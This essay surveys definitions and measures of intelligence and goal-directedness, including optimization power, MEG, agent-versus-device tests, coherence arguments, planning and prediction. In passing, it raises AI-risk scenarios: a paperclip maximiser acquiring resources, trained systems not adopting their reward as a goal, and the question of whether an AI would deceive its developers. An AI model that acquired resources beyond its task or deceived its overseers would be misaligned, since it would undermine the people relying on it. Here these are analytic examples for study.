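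Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy because we see the short program at once. For a system that could only try sequences at random and learn whether each one passed, the first task would be harder. He therefore separates optimization power from impressiveness, which depends on how people search for solutions. This makes the measure consistent but much less useful as a guide to ability. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that a random guess can have the same chance of solving a subtraction problem as a very hard logic problem. A pocket calculator that solves the subtraction problem then gets as many bits as a system that solves the logic problem.

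The score also depends on how many worse outcomes were possible. Armstrong describes an agent that has to print a whole number and wants it to be as small as possible. Printing 0 scores about 33 bits if the printer allows numbers of up to ten digits and about 66 bits if it allows up to twenty, even though the agent does the same thing in both cases.

Playing more games adds bits too. Suppose random moves would beat a grandmaster once in 2⁴⁰ games, so that one win is worth 40 bits. Because the probabilities of independent events multiply, their bits add, and a hundred wins are worth 4,000 bits, though the winner need not have improved since the first game. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, while the machine had to search for good moves in every game, so the total depends on whether we count the programmers' effort or the machine's. In this respect, bits are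 more like what engineers call "work", which accumulates, than "power", which is a rate. A fair comparison between two chess programs must use the same number of games and the same opponents.

### The world without the system

Every score depends on a baseline, which is how probable each outcome would have been without the system. Treating all outcomes as equally likely can give absurd results. If the list includes a vast number of outcomes in which the laws of physics are broken, any system whose goal is for those laws to hold gets an enormous score for doing nothing.

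A better baseline is what we would expect to happen without the system. Suppose a messy room has one chance in 2,048 of becoming tidy by itself. A robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. If we then learn that the chance was really one in a million, the score rises to about 20 bits, though the robot has done nothing more. Some critics find it strange that a measure of what a robot does depends on an observer's beliefs. We can remove some of this dependence by setting up the same messy room many times, with and without the robot, and recording how often it ends up tidy.

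Such an experiment is harder to run on a large and unique system, such as a government or an AI that has already changed the world around it. Armstrong points out that a complete description of an outcome includes whether the system exists in it. To compare worlds with and without the system, we have to say which differences to ignore, and a powerful system may have changed almost everything.

On the drive to the airport, the passenger expects to arrive whichever way the car turns at the next junction, because they know the driver is competent. To get the 10 bits, they have to ignore the driver's skill and imagine random turns, while keeping the roads, the car and the traffic the same. They can do this only if they already know which part of the world is the driver. The measure is therefore better for assessing a system that someone has already picked out than for finding one.

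Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems. He offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate, much as Legg and Hutter defend a formula that no program can compute.

### Adding the size of the stakes

Optimization power depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, so the second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tried to correct this in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) by using utilities, which also measure how much better one outcome is than another.

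Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, leaves an agent's choices unchanged, so it shouldn't change the score. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring each utility relative to that of the worst possible outcome. They then took the share of the default expected utility that came from outcomes at least as good as the actual one, and converted it to bits as before.

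Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 9 and 10, and the system gets the best. The share is 10/19 and the score about 0.93 bits. If we add a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening, the share becomes 1,010/3,019 and the score rises to about 1.58 bits. Under MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's formula, such an addition moves the score towards Yudkowsky's original figure, although they write that it can make the score as low as one likes. In either case, an outcome that can't happen should not affect the score.

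A sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), sets out six conditions for a good measure. It should change smoothly. It should stay the same if we multiply every utility by the same positive number or add the same number to each. It should be zero when expected utility is at its default, meaning what it would have been anyway, and higher whenever expected utility is higher. The score for a gamble between two results should be the average of their scores. The paper proves that any measure meeting all six is expected utility with its zero at the default and some rule for choosing the unit. Such a measure exists, but it would add almost nothing to what expected utility already provides.

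Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the conditions. For example, suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, so it has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. Another gives an even chance of the worst and best outcomes, so it has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits on average. A system that tried to maximise its optimization power would choose the gamble, even though the safe action has higher expected utility.

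These requirements cannot all be met, and Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the rule about averages. His measure is the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce a result at least as good in expectation. An action that changes a great deal for a small benefit then gets credit only for the changes that the benefit required.

Alex Altair defends the use of a bare ranking. In his view, optimization just means that a system's state moves up an ordering, and only agents that choose between gambles need to know how much better one outcome is than another. This distinction is reasonable, but intelligent systems do have to choose between gambles. A ranking also makes it hard to assess a system over time, because it lets us pick out something like the worst or the median moment but doesn't let us add the moments up (*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, 2024). MacDermott,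 Fox and colleagues later formalized a different quantity, how goal-directed a system is, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024).

### Recovery from disturbance

Alex Flint's alternative starts from the physical behaviour of a whole system and doesn't need a ranking or a baseline. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way.

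One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, works out which direction reduces the error, takes a small step that way and repeats. If someone overwrites the current guess while the program is running, later steps correct the change and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Similarly, if someone removes a wall overnight, a team of builders with a blueprint will put it back.

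This is close to James's test of blocking the usual path to a result, but Flint turns it into a matter of degree. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom from any point on the slopes, so it counts as a weak optimizing system, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. If we add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier, and the system of valley, ball and robot can recover from many more kinds of disturbance. But the system also becomes fragile in new ways, since one altered bit in the robot's memory might disable it.

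The two approaches disagree about several cases, including the bottle cap and the liver, which the AI researcher Daniel Filan had raised as problems for definitions of optimization.

| Case | Yudkowsky's optimization power | Flint's optimizing system |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery win | About 24 bits if the winner wanted to win | No: a small disturbance to the draw produces a different winner |
| A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley | No reason to credit it with preferences, since gravity predicts the result | Yes, but a weak one |
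| A cap keeping water in a bottle | Possibly many bits, since few arrangements have all the water inside | No: water that gets out doesn't go back |
| A program that names faces | 10 bits for choosing the right name from 1,024 | No: it computes an answer without moving back to a target after a disturbance |
| The liver of someone who is earning money | Possibly many bits, since the earnings would stop without it | The person and the economy form an optimizing system, but it has no single part that does the optimizing |

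Flint doesn't single out the liver because he thinks we can't always divide a system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A tree grows towards its full size, and may sprout again even if someone cuts it off at the base, but no part of it controls the rest. With his definition, we don't have to imagine the world without the system. But we often can't use it to work out how much of a result is due to one person or machine, which is what a measure of intelligence is supposed to capture.

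The definition doesn't say how much smaller the target set must be than the set of starting points. It also doesn't clearly cover a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one step. Such a program has no series of guesses to disturb, though it does the same job as one that searches step by step. *Defining optimization* notes that definitions of this kind count very simple systems that settle into a fixed state as optimizing, while most people are interested in optimization because it is surprising or impressive.

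The definition also doesn't require learning. A spreading infection can recover from many disturbances, but that doesn't mean the bacteria could work out how to act in an unfamiliar environment. Flint's robustness therefore covers only part of what Legg and Hutter mean by a wide range of environments, and of what Yudkowsky means by "cross-domain".

Flint's concept of retargetability comes closer to a test of general ability. It is how easily a very small physical change can give a system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few numbers in a robot's memory can make it carry a vase to a different place. To make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, someone would have to change the DNA in all its cells, and no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different spot in the valley. Someone could set a highly retargetable system to many different goals, so its present target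 is a poor guide to what it could bring about.

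## When a system has a goal

Optimization power means nothing if we can choose a system's preferences after seeing what it did. For example, a rock lying in a field achieves its goal perfectly if its utility function gives 1 to staying exactly where it is and 0 to everything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to whatever the object actually causes and 0 to anything else it might have caused.

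Legg and Hutter avoid the problem because each of their environments comes with its own reward. To say that a system is good at achieving its own goals, we need a rule for which goals we may attribute to it. A rock, a thermostat and a coin that always lands heads are useful tests of such a rule. Most people would say the rock and the coin have no goals, but would hesitate over the thermostat.

### Goals as a way of predicting

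The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behavior from the laws of physics and its physical make-up. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. On Dennett's view, we can say something has a goal when the intentional stance predicts its behavior well enough to be worth adopting.

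A falling stone fails this test. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. Newton's laws give the parabola directly.

Sutton used Dennett's idea to fill a gap in McCarthy's definition, which measures intelligence by the ability to achieve goals but doesn't say which things have them. According to Matuschak, Sutton considers a system goal-seeking if we understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A resident best understands a thermostat by its outcome, a house at the chosen temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its sensor and switch. Under this definition, whether a system has a goal depends partly on the observer, so the same thermostat can have a goal for the resident but not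 for the technician.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky replaces "useful" with something we can count. Suppose we must send someone a record of events in as few bits as possible. We may add a statement that a certain mind exists, what it wants and how powerful it is, but only if this shortens the rest of the message by more bits than the statement uses. He calls the net saving an "epistemic profit".

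Explaining the coin's behavior by a goal never gives a shorter account, because "it always lands heads" is already a complete description. A goal doesn't shorten the account of thirty random-looking tosses either, since saying that somebody wanted exactly that sequence takes as many bits as reporting it.

Suppose a car starts twenty trips from different places and always ends at the airport, out of 1,024 possible destinations. Listing the destinations takes 10 bits a trip, or 200 in all. Saying that the driver wants to get to the airport might take 40 bits, 10 to name the airport and 30 for the idea of a driver who can find a way there. But "this car always ends up at the airport" is shorter, and describes the car in the same way as the coin. The extra 30 bits are justified only if the goal helps us predict something else, for example that the driver will go round a closed bridge or stop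 for petrol when the tank is low. Yudkowsky therefore expects goals to be the better explanation when we can disturb a system in ways that make its next steps hard to predict but leave the final result predictable.

This test also depends on the observer. Yudkowsky allows that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people by modelling their brains as moving parts, without referring to their goals. A reader of the essay raised another difficulty: if we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries. To decide whether a system has a goal, we have to compare how probable its behaviour would be with a goal and without one.

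### Formal tests

Orseau and colleagues make this comparison with Bayes' rule. Their observer begins with even odds that a system is a "device", which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, or an "agent", which has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. Let D be the average probability of the observed behaviour across the possible devices, weighted by how plausible each device is, and let A be the same average for the possible agents. The probability that the system is an agent is then A/(A + D).

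They tried this on a triangle moving around a walled grid that contained four coloured balloons. The devices could react only to the square in front of them and their own last move, and the agents could only head for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were over 100 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were over 900 to one that it was an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent, because a simple reactive rule would have been even less likely to get it there.

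On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The triangle was almost certainly an agent if the observer allowed for agents that change their minds, but otherwise the device explanation fitted better. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability depends on the observer's assumptions and call it subjective.

The method doesn't require an agent to plan. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go at a high level without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues say it still strongly invites the intentional stance, because a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short.

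However, a planner is itself a program, so it is also a device. If the observer considers every possible program, any agent can be redescribed as a device by including a planner, which adds a fixed length to the program. The evidence for agency can never exceed the penalty for that added length. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for the computing time they need. But they don't penalise agents for the time spent planning, so if the penalty on devices is too large, everything may look like an agent.

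Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as much as possible, so the method might count it as an agent. They propose asking whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm will probably change its prices if it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock will stay the same size if someone widens the pipe.

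The main example is a mouse that stands between two squares on slippery ice. It reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose someone changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. The probabilities of getting the cheese swap, and a mouse that has learned about the new ice will head left in order to slide right. That change is evidence that the mouse was after the cheese and did not simply have a habit of going right.

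A thermostat fails this test because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater it controls with a cooler. It would respond to a cold room by making it colder and colder, as Levine (2026) describes in *Math for AI Safety*. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most systems that learn from rewards. After training, the policy is fixed and won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the change had been present then. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

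MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on *Discovering Agents*, wanted a measure that comes in degrees. They also found that the earlier method could give different answers for two versions of what was essentially the same causal model, depending on which variables someone had labelled as mechanisms. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the amount by which a goal improves our predictions of a system over random guessing. For a single decision between n actions, it is

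MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log p(action) − log(1/n)

Here p(action) is the probability we would assign to the system's action if we assumed it was pursuing the goal with reliability β. The model makes each action's probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β is 0, the model predicts random choices, and as β grows, it assigns a higher probability to the best action. We use whichever β fits the system best, so an agent that often makes mistakes can still count as having a goal. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms.

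Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β gives a probability of 0.8 to running towards the cheese. The average logarithm of our predictions is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or −0.69, if we give each direction a probability of 0.5. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that runs at random scores 0.

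A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score for such behaviour could be given a minus sign, but they leave this out for simplicity. A thermostat therefore keeps its full score when someone connects it to a cooler instead of a heater, even though it now moves the room's temperature the wrong way every time.

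MEG avoids the trivial answer by restricting what the goal can be about. If the goal could refer to the system's own actions, any system that never acts at random would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The measure is therefore informative only for goals about other things, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. It also gives a score of zero to any goal the system can't affect.

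A high MEG isn't the same as high ability. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored optimal policies for crossing a small grid beside a cliff. With a single goal square, the score was 37.8. When they extended the goal to three squares, the score fell to 16.8, although the policy was still optimal. More policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence of aiming at the goal.

The tests give different answers for the three objects:

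| Test | Thermostat | Rock | Coin that always lands heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the intentional stance useful? | Yes for the resident, no for the technician | No | No |
| Agent or device? | About even, since "heat when it's cold" is as simple as "keep it warm" | Device | Device |
| Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Not alone, but yes together with its designers | No | Not alone, but yes together with a cheat who weighted it |
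| MEG | Maximum for keeping the room at the set temperature | Zero, as it has only one option | Maximum for winning a bet on heads, but zero if the winning side varies at random |

The coin can get the maximum MEG score if the bet is always on heads, because its tendency to land heads then looks just like an attempt to win. Varying the bet distinguishes the two, much as changing the ice did for the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only under the observed conditions, and suggest combining it with experiments that change those conditions.

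### Working out the goal and the ability together

Under a goal-based definition of intelligence, an observer who is wrong about a system's goal can also misjudge its ability. Levine describes a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map wrongly marks a highway as the customer's address. Someone who saw only the landing could suppose that the map was correct and the drone's goal was to put pizzas in traffic, in which case it would have succeeded perfectly rather than failed. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a model of the world, so no one can infer both from behaviour without further assumptions.

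Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to infer what a system wants, some to infer how powerful it is, and the rest to check the resulting predictions. If we decide after ten deliveries that the drone wants to put pizzas in traffic, we should expect it to look for a busy road when someone corrects the map. If it flies to the customer's door instead, its goal was reasonable and the earlier misdeliveries came from the bad map.

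Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, accounts for the length of the goal's description in her definition of goal-directed intelligence. To score a policy, we choose a utility function and a set of beliefs, then find the length of the shortest program that does at least as well by them as the policy does. From that length we subtract the bits needed to describe the utility function and the information by which the beliefs depart from a standard starting point. The policy's score is at least the result. Suppose a goal takes 200 bits to state, the beliefs are the standard ones, and the shortest program that achieves the goal as well as our system does takes 5,000 bits. The system then scores at least 4,800 bits.

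This removes the trivial goals. The rock's policy of doing nothing takes only a few bits to describe, so its score can't be higher than that, whatever goal we choose. If a robot twitches in some arbitrary pattern a million steps long, its policy takes many bits to describe, but so does the goal of twitching in exactly that pattern, and subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. The definition is close to optimization power measured against policies drawn at random, with shorter ones more likely, minus the length of the goal.

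Kosoy's definition can underrate skilled players if computing time is unlimited. A short program that searched every possible continuation of a chess game would play perfectly, given enough time, so even a superb player could score only a few bits. To give credit for playing well in the time available, we have to limit the computation that rival policies may use.

A proposal from 2025 reverses the order by measuring ability first and looking for the goal afterwards. Energy and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so a system that is good at acquiring them is probably capable, whatever its goal. For example, a machine built to maximise paperclips and one built to maximise staples might behave alike for a long time as they gather resources, and an observer could recognise both as capable before learning either one's goal.

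This approach avoids the drone problem because we no longer have to guess a system's goal before scoring it. But it still favours some goals over others. An impatient system will neglect resources that pay off only later, and a system whose goal is to shut itself down as soon as possible has little reason to acquire any. Both will get low scores however cleverly they pursue their goals.

### Consistent preferences and utility functions

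Some people have argued that advanced AI systems will have goals because any system that chooses efficiently must act as if it had a utility function. The argument relies on the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. Levine gives its four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
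- **Transitivity:** its preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Continuity:** small changes in probability don't cause abrupt reversals.
- **Independence:** if we mix two lotteries with the same third one in the same proportion, the agent's preference between them stays the same.

If all four hold, there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M exactly when the expected value of u under L is at least as high as under M.

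The argument for applying the theorem to real systems is that agents that break its conditions can end up worse off. Suppose a traveller prefers a ticket to Lyon over one to Geneva, Geneva over Turin, and Turin over Lyon, and will pay a euro for each improvement. Starting with the Lyon ticket, they pay to swap it for Turin, then Geneva, then Lyon again, and end up with their original ticket and three euros less. Levine suggests that competition may select against such agents, and so favour those that we can model well as maximising something.

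In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorem doesn't rule out any behaviour. His example was a robot that just twitches. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to anything else, so it meets the conditions, yet nobody would say it was trying to achieve something. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent could always have a utility function that ranks its actual history above every other. Even the traveller who spent three euros swapping tickets in a circle could be maximising utility, if that was what they wanted to do.

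The dispute matters because some people use the theorem to argue that AI will be dangerous. Most possible behaviour threatens nobody, so if every behaviour fits some utility function, learning that an AI has one gives us no reason to fear it.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees with Shah about the logic but responds with a version of Yudkowsky's test. Under this test, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximiser of expected utility. The twitching robot fails because a program that repeatedly prints "twitch" is much shorter than one that models the world and works out which action leads to the most desirable twitching. The comment also gives a version for ordinary observers, in which a system seems goal-directed to us if treating it as a maximiser is our best way of predicting it.

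Shah replied that this proves too much. Many people without technical training can best model their laptop as pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. His reply works well against the version for ordinary observers, but less well against the shortest-program version, because a laptop's behaviour doesn't depend on how much its owner knows. Another reader raised a practical problem with both versions. To find out whether a new AI is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out how it behaves, and by then we could probably tell what we wanted to know, such as whether it would deceive us.

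Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives a different reply, that consistency can push systems towards pursuing goals without logically requiring them to. For example, if the traveller cares about money and destinations, going in a circle leaves them worse off by their own standards, so they have a reason to remove the inconsistency. The twitching robot has no such reason, because it doesn't care about any outcome.

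Shah is right about the theorem, and the replies succeed only by assuming that the system already cares about outcomes in the world and not just about its own behaviour. Training could make that assumption true. Reinforcement learning, the main method for training AI agents, scores a system's actions with a numerical reward, and if the reward depends on results, a system that wastes effort going in circles will score badly. But Levine warns that a system trained this way often doesn't adopt the reward as its own goal, especially when it later works in unfamiliar conditions. Whether capable systems will have goals, and which ones, therefore depends on how people train them and can't be derived from the theorem.

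### Whether goals can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no test can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system.

Goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin or to win within an hour. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Whenever a goal fits some behaviour, we can add a detail to get another goal that also fits it.

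Rajcic and Søgaard also describe cases in which a system's circumstances hide its goal. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one that wanders at random. MEG gives both mice a score of zero, and Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because MEG fails to separate having a goal from being able to reach it. In a maze with a black hole, the mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it goes, and whether its choices affect the outcome depends on how we describe the outcomes.

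Other agents make the measurement even harder. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese and the first runs away from it, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculations soon become too large to do.

Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether looking inside a system could get round these problems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, so there may be no single thing to look for. The result is fairly weak evidence, since the networks were tiny and another way of reading them might have worked. They also cite research in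 which mouse brains tracked progress through a task. This pattern could lead to several different outcomes and didn't require the mouse to represent any particular goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard show that behaviour in one setting rarely determines a goal, but we can usually learn more by changing the setting. If we offer the mouse olives as well as cheese, we learn whether it was after cheese or any food. If we move the cheese, we learn whether it wanted that piece or was going to that corner. Each experiment rules out some goals that fitted the earlier behaviour, and observers who disagreed at first often come to agree.

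No real series of experiments rules out every alternative goal, though. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour can identify a goal in principle if the observer can see everything and design new environments, and the agent pursues its goal perfectly in all of them. These conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. Two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test so far may lead to different behaviour in an untested situation.

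None of this matters for a test of capacity, because the tester supplies the goal. An observer's choices affect the result only when we ask how well a system achieves its own goal. Two observers of the same car trip can disagree about whether it succeeded if they attribute different goals to the driver. Anyone who calls a system intelligent in this second sense should therefore say which goal they attribute to it and what they did to rule out others.

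## Planning and prediction

Planning means using a model of the world to compare courses of action before acting. Two drivers may both reach Lyon on time even if only one of them planned, by comparing the motorway with the mountain road before leaving, while the other took the motorway out of habit.

Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to show what looking ahead adds. An agent at the bottom can rest or climb. Resting in round k earns 2^(−k−4), and climbing earns nothing. An agent at the top slides down no matter what it does, and sliding in round k earns 2^(−k).

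Over two successive rounds, k and k + 1, resting twice earns 1/16 + 1/32, or about 0.09, in units of 2^(−k). Climbing and then sliding earns 0 + 1/2, or 0.5, more than five times as much. An agent that considers only the next reward compares 1/16 with 0 and stays at the bottom, except when one of its occasional random actions takes it up. Legg and Hutter's forward-looking agent adds its estimates of the next two rewards, so it climbs. Those estimates come from experience, so it must have climbed by chance at least once before.

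Among the agents Legg and Hutter compare here, only one that looks two steps ahead will choose to climb. But other designs could get up the slide without planning. An engineer could build in a reflex to climb whenever the agent is at the bottom, or the agent could learn the habit by trial and error. Q-learning, for example, stores a value for each action that includes the rewards that usually come later. Once the value of climbing is high enough, the agent climbs without working out what will happen next.

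An observer would see the same climb in each case. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) makes this point about a turn at a junction, which might come from weighing two routes, from a stored response or from a local rule. Changing the situation helps to tell these causes apart, as it did with the mouse on the ice. If someone puts up a sign saying that sliding no longer earns anything, a planner that can read will stop climbing at once. The habit will last until enough wasted climbs have lowered the stored value, and the reflex will never stop.

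Even an immediate change doesn't prove planning, because some learners store predictions of which places they will visit and can adapt to new rewards without working through each route again. Researchers therefore also study what happens inside the learner. Sion describes a 2007 experiment in which Johnson and Redish recorded brain activity in rats at a difficult choice point in a maze. The activity briefly represented places ahead of the rat, sometimes along one path and then along another.

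Legg and Hutter's definition requires only the results of planning, so even their gigantic table of precomputed answers could meet it. They mention R. R. Gudwin, who thinks a test must also examine a system's architecture. Legg and Hutter have the better case for measuring what a system can achieve, since a reflex is as useful as a plan that produces the same result. In practice, though, a system that must succeed in a wide range of environments benefits from planning, because engineers can't supply a reflex for every situation and learning by trial and error is dangerous when the error could be driving onto a collapsed bridge.

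### Searching before acting

A planner can make its mistakes in the model, where they waste only computing time. Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, explains why this matters by distinguishing two things people call optimization, selection and control. In selection, a process tries many options, evaluates each one and outputs the best. A program that searches for good neural network settings does this. It can try any option at any time, and its bad attempts don't matter if the final output is good.

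In control, a system gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile flies a single path, and each turn affects which turns it can make next. By the time it has full feedback, it can no longer change course. We can measure the optimization power of a selection process by comparing its output with an option drawn at random from the list it searched. For the missile, we have to imagine the paths it didn't take, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

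A chess program uses both selection and control. It is a controller because it can't take back a move in a real game, but before each move it tries out many possible moves in its model of the game. Planning here means this kind of selection inside a model for the sake of control. Demski calls it the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. But the search can only be as good as the model. Levine's delivery drone might find the best route on its map and still put the pizza down in traffic because the map is wrong.

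Many controllers don't search. A thermostat reacts to the temperature, and a plant achieves complicated results with no apparent representation of a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is going, but it probably calculates its course from a formula without comparing alternatives. Demski wrote the essay partly in reply to researchers who reserved the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally. He objected that this usage leaves out powerful things like plants, and thinks systems begin to seem like agents some way before they use search.

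The distinction between selection and control isn't sharp. A gambler facing a row of slot machines can go back to any machine, as in selection, but wins or loses money on every pull, as in control. Demski suggests that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. The terms are useful here because controllers that don't search often come from selection, as plants that grow towards light came from natural selection.

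### Prediction and steering

To plan, a system has to predict what each course of action would lead to and then choose among the results. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, similarly divide intelligence into prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions so that the world ends up in states the system ranks highly. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have little in common inside, but all turn some other kind of energy into motion. On this view, anything that predicts and steers counts as intelligent, whatever is inside it.

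The page argues that we can score prediction objectively, although the obvious method fails. Suppose it rains on 80 per cent of days like today, and we give a forecaster a score equal to the probability they assigned to what happened. A forecaster who says 80 per cent will average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. One who claims to be certain of rain will average 0.8, so this method rewards exaggeration. If we use the logarithm of the probability instead, the honest forecast gets the best average:

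| Stated chance of rain | Average probability score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.56 | −0.59 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | Minus infinity |

Other scoring rules also reward honesty, but according to the page only the logarithm gives the same total however we divide up the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to a blue sky and, if the sky is blue, 0.9 to dry ground. The probability of both is 0.72. If both happen, the forecaster scores −0.33, whether we take the natural logarithm of 0.72 or add those of 0.8 and 0.9. A forecaster therefore can't gain by splitting one question into two. AI developers use logarithmic scores to train models to predict.

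Good predictors with the same information tend to converge, because there is only one reality to check their forecasts against. Any system that gets good at predicting the view from a window will expect the sky to be blue, grey or black. Good planners need not converge, because they can have different goals. Two opposing generals may be equally skilled and want opposite results. Much of their skill doesn't depend on the goal, just as a driving instructor can teach people without knowing where they will want to go. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem makes a similar division between an agent's beliefs and its utility function.

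More data and computing power will often correct a system's mistaken predictions, but they won't necessarily give it the goal its developers wanted. The book's argument about danger begins with this difference. There are also limits to how much forecasters' predictions converge. Forecasters with different evidence can reasonably disagree, and none has time to become accurate about everything, so two excellent forecasters may know very different things because one studied storms and the other studied share prices.

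The page uses the stock market as its example of a predictor. Today's share price is a good guide to tomorrow's, because anyone who knew better could make money by trading until the price was right. Warren Buffett made $12 billion in six years by investing in Bank of America, but he only had to out-predict the market on one company, not on most of them. The page's example of a steerer is the chess program Stockfish, which brings about checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. Neither example involves only prediction or only steering. The market's forecasts come from traders steering towards profit, which fits the page's further claim that strong prediction itself needs steering.

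Aesop's fox shows what can go wrong when a mind fails to keep planning and prediction separate. The fox can't reach some grapes and decides they were probably sour. His failure to reach them is no evidence of how they taste, but he has let it change his prediction. Suppose a rabbit that can jump higher offers to fetch them for a tiny price, and the fox refuses. If he wanted the grapes, he has missed a bargain, and if he didn't, he wasted energy jumping for them.

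### Prediction as the core of intelligence

Some writers think prediction is more basic than planning. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to brain research, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that the brain's cortex constantly predicts what the senses will report, and that this ability is what makes us intelligent. A person lying still in the dark and thinking is just as intelligent as one who is active. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, also treats prediction as central to intelligence in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), and takes the success of language models as evidence for this view.

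Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares this view with five others, which define intelligence as what IQ tests measure, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, or learning efficiently. Chen judges them by four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, under which a good definition should stay close to the ordinary meaning of the word, be exact, help people make discoveries, and be simple.

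Defining intelligence as the ability to predict makes it fairly easy to test in people and machines, because we can check whether a forecast came true. Many intelligence tests already measure prediction by asking which number or shape comes next. Supporters of this definition add that it explains how agents achieve goals, which other definitions leave open. But a thermostat acts non-randomly without predicting anything, so supporters go too far when they claim that an agent that couldn't predict the results of its actions would in effect act at random.

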